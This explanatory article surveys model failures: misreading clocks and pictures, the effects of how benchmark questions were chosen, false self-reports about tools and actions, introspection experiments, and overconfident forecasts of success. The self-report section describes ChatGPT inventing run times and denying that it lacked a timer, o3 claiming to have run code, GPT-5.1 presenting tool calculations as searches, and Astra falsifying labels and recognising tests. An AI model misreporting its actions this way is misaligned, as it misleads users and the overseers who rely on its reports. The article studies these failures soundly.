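Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. In Rojas's breakdown, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture in 31 percent of all wrong answers and miscounted distinct objects in 23 percent.

The 73 percent partly reflects the makeup of the exam, because 58 percent of the questions include a picture. If pictures caused no additional trouble, those questions would account for about 58 percent of the errors. Per question, models made at least about twice as many errors when there was a picture as when there wasn't, which is a large difference but smaller than the 73 percent alone suggests.

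Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols, probably because of how models process pictures. In most designs, software cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, much as it does with tokens of text. When a model reasons about "strawberry", it can write out the letters and check them one at a time. When it reasons about the mugs, it writes out a description of the picture, and the rest of its reasoning depends on whether that description is right. If the model has written that the third mug is steaming when it isn't, a careful count based on the description still gives the wrong number.

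The low scores in *An Exam for Active Observers*, where the models ran at their highest effort settings, are consistent with this explanation. Tools might help more than further reasoning. Faisal notes that the models in Google's exam had no web search and could not run code, so they could not crop and enlarge the neon sign. Some products let models do this, and their users may see fewer of these mistakes.

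### Reading a clock

The best-documented visual failure is in reading analog clocks. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, includes ClockBench, a benchmark for this task. The best model read 50.1 percent of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

Adults rarely notice how many steps it takes to read an analog clock. A reader has to find the hands, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, and convert two angles into a time. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute. The hour hand moves 30 degrees an hour, or half a degree a minute, so it also roughly indicates the minutes and can serve as a check on the minute hand. *Lost in Time* (2025), a study of clocks and calendars, lists the mental abilities people use for the task, including spatial understanding, working memory and sustained attention. A tester therefore can't tell from a wrong time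 alone which step went wrong.

Even a program built only to read clocks can confuse the hands. *It's About Time* (2021) describes one that read a clock at 10:31 as 6:51. The two hands looked about equally long, and the program swapped them. A person can rule out 6:51 because the hour hand would then be almost at the 7, and the hand that the program took for the hour hand was close to the 6.

When asked to read a clock, general-purpose models often answer "10:10" whatever it shows. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, gave this answer for 72.9 percent of photographs of real clocks and 50.7 percent of computer-generated ones. Few of the clocks in the benchmark showed 10:10. Advertisers usually set watches to about ten past ten because the hands then frame the maker's name, so pictures of clocks on the internet show that time far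 more often than any other.

This suggests that the model recognizes a clock and then gives the most common time, much as some small models answered "1" to nearly every question about letter counts. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, likewise think the probable cause is a lack of training images showing clocks at varied times. They tested whether further training could solve the problem for GPT-4.1. They found that models were making progress but were still limited in how well they generalized across different kinds of clocks. Too few training images probably explain much of the problem, but a model given more of them may learn to read familiar dials without learning a method that works on any dial.

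Models also prefer common answers when reading other instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* reports that their readings cluster at multiples of ten, even when the models are allowed to reason. This habit can produce right answers. When a needle pointed to 20 amperes, GPT-5 reasoned about the scale and answered 26, while the smaller GPT-5-Mini answered 20, which the researchers describe as a correct guess. A benchmark with many round readings would therefore overstate how well models read dials.

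The ClockBench figure predates the models released in autumn 2026, and no score for them seems to be public. A November 2026 study of image generators, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a purpose-built clock reader to read the clocks in its pictures. The researchers evidently thought the two models read clocks well enough to be useful, which hints at improvement since the models that said "10:10" but doesn't show how often the newer ones are right.

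### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed for Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5) failed it. This excluded every easy question that all five answered correctly every time, and there may be very many of those. So a model that scores 97 percent on the exam doesn't get 3 percent of ordinary easy questions wrong.

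Suppose a model always answers 95 of 100 everyday questions correctly and fails each of the other five 10 percent of the time. Its error rate is 0.5 percent on all 100 questions, but 10 percent on an exam made up of only those five. To calculate the everyday error rate from the exam score, one would need to know what share of everyday questions would have passed the screening.

The screening probably widens the Family Reliability Gap as well. The rule removed questions that models always answer correctly, which add nothing to the gap, and kept those they sometimes fail, which add a lot. The effect is weaker for the three variants in each family, since the rule applied to the seeds. It is also weaker for models that were not among the five, although a new version may well share its predecessor's weaknesses.

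Inherited weaknesses could affect the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models in the screening and OpenAI had only one, so the exam may test the weaknesses of Gemini and Claude models more than those of GPT models. OpenAI's models took the top two places on a single attempt. Nothing shows that the screening caused this, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

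The researchers also chose questions that are easy for people, but the human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, according to Faisal, while the leading models scored 96 to 98 percent. The exam therefore provides no evidence that people outperform the best models when each gets one try. People might do better on the strict family score if their errors came mostly from haste and they rarely repeated them. But the raters' average doesn't measure repeated attempts, so it can't be compared with the models' 85.8 percent.

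Kelly and colleagues have good reasons for the design despite these limits. They argue that most benchmarks measure how difficult a task a model can manage, in increasingly specialized subjects, which hides failures on basic tasks. Someone who wants to automate a process, or to use a model where mistakes are serious, needs to be confident it will work every time. A model that solves one question and fails a nearly identical one also leaves people unsure what they can use it for. For these purposes, asking a question that every model always gets right wastes an attempt, because it can't distinguish a reliable model from a slightly less reliable one.

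Kim, Gu and colleagues, who study how to measure reliability, support this last point with a calculation. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 questions, and a tester wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of one in a million. With randomly chosen questions, this would take about ten million answers. Searching for questions that models fail takes much less work, but the result no longer describes a typical question.

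Reliability matters most when a model works through a long series of steps without supervision. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) also distinguishes success on one attempt from consistent success for this kind of work. Rojas warns that a model that scores 96 to 98 percent on a single try can still fail most tasks with many steps. The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent, since at 97 percent per step, the chance of completing 23 steps without an error is just under one half. But the 97 percent comes from questions selected for being troublesome. Most steps in a real task are not troublesome, and a model can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. The exam is a reason to test a model repeatedly on a long task before relying on it, but the scores can't predict how often the model will fail the task.

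Google plans to keep the exam difficult. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Until December 15, participants can submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to influence future versions. New questions will keep the exam useful as models improve, but they will make scores hard to compare over time. If the next version contains only questions that models get wrong in late 2026, a better model could easily score lower on it than Astra did on this one.

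## What models say about their tools, actions and methods

A language model's statements about itself, called self-reports, can be wrong about its tools, its actions, its limits or how it reached an answer. They are harder to check than a count of the coffee mugs in Humanity's First Exam, where anyone who looks at the picture can see a mistake. If a model writes that it has searched the web, run a program or added two numbers in a certain way, the user may see only that sentence.

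### A mile run in five seconds

In spring 2026 a TikTok creator known as Husk told ChatGPT's voice mode that he was going to run a mile and asked it to time him. About five seconds later he said he was back. According to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026), ChatGPT gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Landymore, who covered the video for Futurism, adds that ChatGPT then insisted that Husk was mistaken.

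When an interviewer showed him the video, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the voice mode had no timer. In Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, he calls the problem "a known issue" and guesses that such a feature may take another year to work well. Husk played Altman's answer to ChatGPT, which replied that Altman was talking about other voice models and that "I definitely have a time capability." It then gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds for another mile that was almost instant.

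Both times would be normal for an amateur running a mile, which suggests that the model gave a likely continuation of a conversation about a run. In such a conversation, "10 minutes and 12 seconds" is far more likely than "five seconds". Nothing indicates that anybody programmed this answer, although Business Report concludes that OpenAI's product "was programmed to lie". Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT's text model also seems to make up a duration when people ask how long a conversation has lasted.

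Husk's clips show that ChatGPT can claim to have a tool it lacks and may keep claiming this when challenged. They can't show how often it invents a time, because he makes videos about failures.

Giving a model a timer is easier than stopping it from claiming to have tools it lacks, and a timer would not prevent such claims about other tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of that model, describes tests in which Astra had a clock tool for checking the time and waiting. It's unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the missing timer or the false claims in voice mode. After the company released a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, the videos described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* show tests of letter counting instead. The model found two e's in "seventeen", which has four.

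### Code that never ran

False claims about actions became a subject of research in April 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson et al., 2025) reports tests of an early version by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In these tests, o3 could not run code but often claimed to have done so.

One user asked o3 for a 512-bit prime number, which has about 154 digits. The model supplied a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

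The researchers deliberately looked for such claims, partly by having another model question o3, so their examples don't show how common the claims were in ordinary use. But they found that OpenAI's reasoning models of the time made these claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning mode. So a model that is better at mathematics won't necessarily give a more reliable account of how it reached its answers.

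A model can also claim to have read something it was never given, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the biography *Doctor Fry*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, uses the term "input hallucinations" for this kind of invention and for claims to have tools that were never provided. In 2025, OpenAI tested for invented content by removing the images from questions about charts. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time.

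### How often models misreport their actions

The clearest figures from 2026 come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. In one test, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not mention this. OpenAI reports that at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 1.6 percent. When the testers instead gave Astra a simulated time limit of between four minutes and a year, it failed 2.5 to 3.3 percent of the time.

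These figures make Sol's failure rate almost fifty times Astra's. In its first comparison, published at Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a tenfold difference. The company revised the test slightly in the following weeks, which probably explains the change. The size of the improvement evidently depends a good deal on the test's details.

A model can fail without making a false statement, because answering from memory without mentioning the search leaves out something the user needs to know. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions that its products normally give a model to prevent this behavior, so ChatGPT's users probably encountered the problem less than 77.8 percent of the time, even on tasks like these.

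In programming tasks, OpenAI counts false reports of completed actions, available tools, checks, and ongoing background work. GPT-5.6 Sol made such reports four times as often as Astra in the original test, and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol in the revised one. Because the test changed, these ratios don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. OpenAI also chose tasks likely to provoke dishonest reports, so the absolute rates would not apply to ordinary programming.

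OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test for deception in ordinary use. The company took past conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each. Software then labeled the deceptive replies. OpenAI used the results mainly to check that the new model was not much worse than the old one. In August 2025, it had reported deception in 4.8 percent of o3's replies and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's in conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. These rates cover several kinds of deception, so false claims about tools and actions must have been rarer, but someone who sent a model hundreds of requests would still have come across some.

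"Deception" in these tests means that a reply misleads the user, whether or not the model intended it. In most cases nobody can tell whether it did. A few experiments are closer to deliberate falsification. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for strategic deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that required labeling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. In its answers to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

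Low rates like Astra's can be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way about how the model behaves elsewhere. This doubt is weaker for the test with the missing search tool, because the task is simple and contains no obvious temptation. But OpenAI designed and ran that test on its own product, and no outside group seems to have repeated it.

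### Running out of room too early

Most of these errors make a model seem more capable than it is. The best-documented error about limits goes the other way. Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin, discovered it while adapting Devin to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. (An agent is a system in which a model works through many steps using tools.)

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model began summarizing its progress and hurrying to finish as it approached the end of its context window. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

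Cognition called this "context anxiety", though the behavior is not evidence that the model feels anything. An instruction at the start of the conversation did not stop it, so the engineers also added a reminder at the end of the prompt. When they switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, the model worked normally.

The model's estimate of its remaining room probably explains the shortcuts. The length of the conversation alone can't, because the trick worked by adding window space that went unused, which did not make the text any shorter. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a feature of Sonnet 4.5 in which software gives the model its total token budget and, after each tool call, the number of tokens left. If Devin used this feature, the model would have received a much larger number after the change.

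*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, such as judging one's own progress, from control, such as changing strategy in response. Sonnet 4.5's control was sensible, since a model that is about to run out of space should write its conclusion. But its monitoring was wrong. It misjudged how much space remained, so it left work unfinished.

Sonnet 4.5's notes for later use had a similar weakness. The model often saved summaries in files without being told to, especially near the end of its context window. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, Devin did worse because the notes left out details that the model later needed.

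Cognition observed this in its own product and published no figures on how large the estimation error was or how often it made the model's work worse. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported the findings for Fortune but relied on the company's post, so the article isn't independent confirmation. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. The case is still useful because the model's wrong estimate of its own limits affected its work even though nobody had asked it about its context window.

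### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can expose a false statement about a timer or a code runner by checking which tools the model had, but to check a model's account of its own calculation, they have to look inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

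To follow the actual calculation, the researchers trained a second network to break the model's vectors down into features, which are patterns that become active for something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and tested the result by changing features and seeing what the model did.

Researchers found that the model added two numbers by two routes at the same time. One route estimated the rough size of the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and neither carried a 1. For example, if the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, the answer must be 95.

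The model's explanation describes a valid method that gives the right answer, so a user would have no reason to doubt it, but the model used a different method to get 95. In the same study, the researchers asked the model to solve a harder problem step by step. It wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but they found no sign that it had done so. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backward from that answer and chose an intermediate value that would lead to it.

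Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did. Their failure to find a cosine calculation is therefore weaker evidence than their discovery of two routes for addition, which they also tested. Both results come from one small model without a reasoning mode.

Models with a reasoning mode are trained to work through problems in writing, but the steps they write are often incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. Written steps can show work that the model used, such as a spelled-out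 "strawberry", but they don't necessarily show everything that affected the answer.

### Why models misdescribe themselves

One proposed cause is the text models learn from. People wrote most of it, and people own laptops, run programs and time their runs. A programmer who posts code on a forum often adds that it worked when they tried it. A model trained on such text can produce the same sentence without having tried the code. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a model misdescribes how it adds numbers. Models learn to explain addition from people's explanations but have to develop their own method of doing it, and nothing in training makes the explanation match the method.

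Text about earlier models can also mislead a model about itself. Developers collect most of a model's training data before anyone can write about the finished model, so the data describes its predecessors and competitors. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, often told users that it was ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained many of ChatGPT's replies. A model's tools are even harder to learn about from training data, because they vary between products. The same model may be able to run code in a programming product but not in a chat window.

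The software can list a model's tools in its context, which usually shows whether a search tool is available and whether it returned anything. This makes missing information a less likely explanation for the 77.8 percent failure rate. Astra's much lower rate also suggests that training can largely fix this problem.

Another proposed cause is that a model has no full record of its own processing. Its context contains the conversation and the results of tool calls, but no description of how the model chose each word. Some products also remove a model's reasoning from the context before the user's next message. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that this contributed to o3's fabrications. When a user asked how o3 had found its prime number, o3 could no longer see its reasoning, so it had to produce an explanation or admit that it had none.

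While a model writes, attention gives it access to vectors computed for earlier tokens, and these vectors contain traces of how it processed those tokens. The model could in principle use them to describe what it did. But its training rarely rewards it for doing so accurately, because the people and programs that judge its answers can't see the vectors, so they can't check such a description.

Training can also reward false reports directly. A program that checks whether a number is prime gives the same reward whether the model calculated its answer or guessed, and people who rate answers may prefer a confident answer to an admission that a tool is missing. If a wrong answer and "I can't do that" both get no reward, guessing raises a model's average reward even when only one guess in ten is right.

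OpenAI reported that a bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded the model for using its web tool even when it wasn't searching for anything. The model learned to do calculations with the tool and present this to the user as a search. OpenAI later found that this behavior accounted for most of the model's deceptive replies in actual use. It was still checking for the behavior in GPT-5.4.

These causes are easier to separate in some cases than in others. The reward explains GPT-5.1's false searches well, because the developers found the bug in it. The schoolbook answer about adding 36 and 59 most likely came from human explanations. The invented running times could have come from stories about runners, the lack of a clock, or a preference for helpful-sounding replies. No published experiment seems to have tested which mattered most.

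### When a self-report is accurate

Some of what models report about themselves does depend on what happens inside them. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to unfamiliar names. Features that lead to a reply such as "I don't know" are active by default. When a question mentions somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress these default features. The default features stay active for a made-up name like Michael Batkin, so the model replies that it doesn't know what sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

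The model's admission of ignorance therefore depended on an internal signal. But that signal responds to how familiar a name is, and a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he had not written. The researchers think his familiar name suppressed the "I don't know" response when it should have stayed active.

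A more direct test is to insert a concept into a model's activity and check whether the model detects it. Lindsey (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the model's activity while it processed a word for a concept, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a vector for that concept. He added this vector to the model's activity in a different conversation, in which he told the model that researchers might insert a thought and asked whether it detected one.

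In one trial he inserted a vector for text written in capital letters. The model said it noticed what seemed to be an inserted thought related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything on the subject, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, noticed and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable strength and layer (roughly two thirds of the way through the model). In 100 trials in which Lindsey inserted nothing, it never claimed to notice an inserted thought. Its true rate of false alarms is therefore probably below 3 percent, so lucky guesses can't explain the 20 percent.

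Lindsey asked the model unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, to check whether the inserted vector simply made it more inclined to say yes to anything. The model did not answer yes more often with the vector inserted.

In another experiment, he made it appear that the model had written a word that did not fit the conversation, such as "bread" in reply to a question about a crooked painting. When he asked whether it had meant to write this, the model usually said that the word was a mistake. When he repeated the trial but inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for choosing it. The model apparently used its earlier activity as well as the text to decide whether it had meant to write the word.

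This is evidence that a self-report can draw on the model's internal state. It also shows how an accurate process can lead to a false report, because the model had never chosen the word and invented the reason it gave. Lindsey warns that his experiment supported only the model's detection and naming of a concept. Anything else the model wrote about how the thought felt or where it came from may have been made up.

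Opus 4.1 missed about four in five concepts even under the best conditions. When the insertion was too weak, the model did not detect it, and when it was too strong, the replies became confused. The test was also artificial, because nobody inserts vectors into a model during ordinary use and the prompt described what to look for. A model that sometimes detects an inserted concept may still be unable to describe how it adds two numbers.

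Other experiments tested whether a model knows more about its own behavior than an outside observer could learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of the answers they would give to a question, such as the second letter. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 31.8 percent of the time. The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on more complex tasks, such as those with longer answers.

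Models can also describe habits that nobody has described to them. For *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of risky economic choices, with no text that called the choices risky. The model then described its attitude with words like "bold". When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it sometimes reported that its code was insecure. These reports concern general tendencies and give no reason to believe a model's claim about what it did in a particular conversation.

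Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge models have. Liu and colleagues cite some studies that find something like human reflection and others that find models far from able to judge their own answers. The disagreement is partly about the word "metacognition", which researchers use for anything from revising a draft to monitoring an internal state. The studies described here also measure different things, so a model could do well in one and badly in another. The next section covers models' ability to state their probability of success on a task, which is easier to measure.

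### What developers ask models to say

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules for how their models should describe themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls for them to be open with users about their knowledge, confidence, abilities and actions, especially when a user may be mistaken about what the model can do. A person who asks a voice mode without a timer to time a run may be making this mistake.

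Anthropic published its constitution, a similar document for Claude, in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and any mistakes it made. Claude may decline to share information about itself but should not lie about itself or its reasoning. The reasoning it writes before an answer should also reflect the true reasoning behind its behavior.

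A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already had a rule about being open about abilities when GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a missing search tool in more than three quarters of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI says it trained Astra on a large and varied set of examples showing how the Model Spec applies in practice, and changed other parts of the training. Astra's results are much better, but OpenAI has not shown how much of the improvement came from those examples.

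The rules about tools and actions are the easier ones to follow, because the relevant facts are usually in the model's context. Users can often check these facts too, because many products show when a model runs code or searches the web. If a model claims to have run a program but the product shows no sign of it, the claim is probably false.

A model may not be able to follow the rule about true reasoning fully. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no reliable way to find out that it had added 36 and 59 by two routes, so it could still have described the schoolbook method while sincerely trying to explain itself. It would have been more accurate to say that it did not know how it had reached 95, and then give the user a way to check the sum.

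## Predicting their own success

A tester can check a model's forecast of its own success against the result without looking inside the model. Good forecasts would also help a programmer who gives a model ten bugs to fix decide which fixes to check first, and help an unsupervised agent decide when to stop and ask for help.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

A model's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. Of all the tasks to which a calibrated model gives a 70 percent chance, it solves about 70 percent. The most common departure from calibration is overconfidence:

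overconfidence = average forecast − actual success rate

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher forecasts of success to tasks it will solve than to tasks it will fail. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

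A model can discriminate well between tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail and still be badly overconfident. The table shows hypothetical forecasts by two models that each solve the first two of five tasks and fail the other three.

| Task | Result | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | 95% | 40% |
| 2 | Solved | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | Failed | 85% | 40% |
| 4 | Failed | 80% | 40% |
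| 5 | Failed | 75% | 40% |
| Average | 40% solved | 85% | 40% |

Model A ranks the tasks perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, but it is overconfident by 45 percentage points. Model B gives all five tasks the same forecast, so its AUROC is only 0.5, though it is not overconfident. Model A's error is easier to correct because someone who knows its record can treat any forecast below 90 percent as a warning. Adjusting Model B's identical forecasts can't produce a ranking.

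### Forecasts before a task

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Larger models were better at this, according to the summary in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026).

Models' choices can show the same ability. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could either answer a science question directly or first search for knowledge they lacked. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong, so their decisions to search partly predicted their errors.

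Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, got more mixed results for programming. In the first of three experiments, they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve a task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

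Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling apart the tasks they would succeed at and those they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the ability to tell the tasks apart seemed to improve too, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

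More recently, *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The models saw only the task description before making their forecasts. GLM-5.2, the strongest model in the comparison, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The figures were 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B, a much smaller model, and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

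Part of GLM-5.2's advantage may come from its being better at the tasks. If two models both forecast 80 percent, and one succeeds 65 percent of the time and the other 42 percent, they are overconfident by 15 and 38 points, even though their forecasts show no difference in self-knowledge. Better task performance may also explain part of the trend among Claude models.

### Accepting work when failure is costly

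Suppose a success earns one dollar and a failure loses one dollar. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80 percent accepts the task, because its expected gain is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 dollars. If its true chance is 40 percent, it loses 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 dollars on average. At these stakes, it should accept only tasks it has a more than 50 percent chance of solving.

The same overconfidence costs more when each failure costs more. If a success earns one dollar and a failure loses nine, a model needs a success rate above 90 percent to make money on average. A model that forecasts a 95 percent chance of success would gain an average of 50 cents per task if the forecast were right, but if it actually succeeds 70 percent of the time, it loses an average of two dollars per task.

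In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row at the one-dollar stakes. The model gave a forecast for each contract and then accepted or declined it. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in its context, so it could learn from them. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model had a 50 percent chance of solving each one. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. They ran 512 of these sequences.

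GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4, which is more capable than some of the Sonnets, did worse than all of them.

Sonnet 3.5 made money because it began to decline some of the contracts it already rated itself less likely to fulfill. Its discrimination stayed about the same, so it did not become better at telling which contracts it could fulfill. Model A in the table could also earn more by declining tasks. All five of its forecasts are above 50 percent, so it would accept every task and lose a dollar. If it accepted only the two tasks with the highest forecasts, it would earn two dollars.

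Failing at tasks made some models less overconfident, but all of them remained overconfident. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast of success was still above 50 percent, even though the models had failed about half of the tasks they attempted. Sonnet 3.5's forecasts fell much less than the share of contracts it accepted, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. It turned down contracts that were still mildly profitable by its own forecasts, which partly made up for its overconfidence.

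The researchers also found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts. The forecasts were the main problem, so telling a model to weigh costs and benefits more carefully would probably not help much.

### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts of its own success improve as it learns more about a task. They used 499 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which models have to repair real programs. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per problem. After each call, the models estimated their chance of eventually succeeding, and they did so once more after submitting their answer.

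All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. After finishing a task, four models, all from OpenAI, distinguished successes from failures significantly better than they had after the first step.

As they worked, the Sonnet models' discrimination between problems they would solve and problems they would fail first improved, then fell below its starting level. Their forecasts rose quickly on the problems they would solve, which set the two groups apart. But their forecasts also rose slowly on the problems they would fail, which gradually closed the gap. A user who asked one of these models about its chances late in a failing attempt would have got a more reassuring answer than at the start.

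*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. A second copy of the same model made the forecasts. It examined the program before any work began, read the record of an unfinished attempt, or reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the program). It could not run any tests.

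| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Here the forecasts fell during the work, and Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident. Forecasts fell about as much for successful attempts as for failures, and Claude's fell slightly more for its successes, so a drop did not indicate that anything had gone wrong.

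These results seem to contradict those from the Sonnet models, but the experiments differed. In the earlier one, the model doing the work judged its own progress, whereas here a separate copy read a record of the work and was prompted to look for signs of confusion. The problems were also harder and the models were different, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

The rise after the last stage is easier to explain. The reviewer saw the finished patch but not the failed attempts that came before it. In one task, the model had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45 percent chance of success because it couldn't look up the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it gave 82 percent, but the patch failed.

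Across the three models, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 for predictions made before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 for judgments of the finished patch. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the two stages are not statistically significant. Even after reading the finished patches, the models had little ability to pick out the bad ones.

Kaddour and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence by telling the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was right. This lowered it by up to 15 percentage points, but each review cost a little over twice as much. The change lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, 11 and 12 points, so the model was no better at telling them apart. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's forecasts more for bad patches, but their improvement at telling good patches from bad was too small to be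 certain.

A simple statistical correction based on past results calibrated GPT-5.2-Codex almost perfectly, better than the request to find bugs did. But the model was so poor at distinguishing correct patches from incorrect ones that a calibrated forecast would have to be close to 35 percent for nearly every patch. A programmer could not use such forecasts to decide which fixes to check first.

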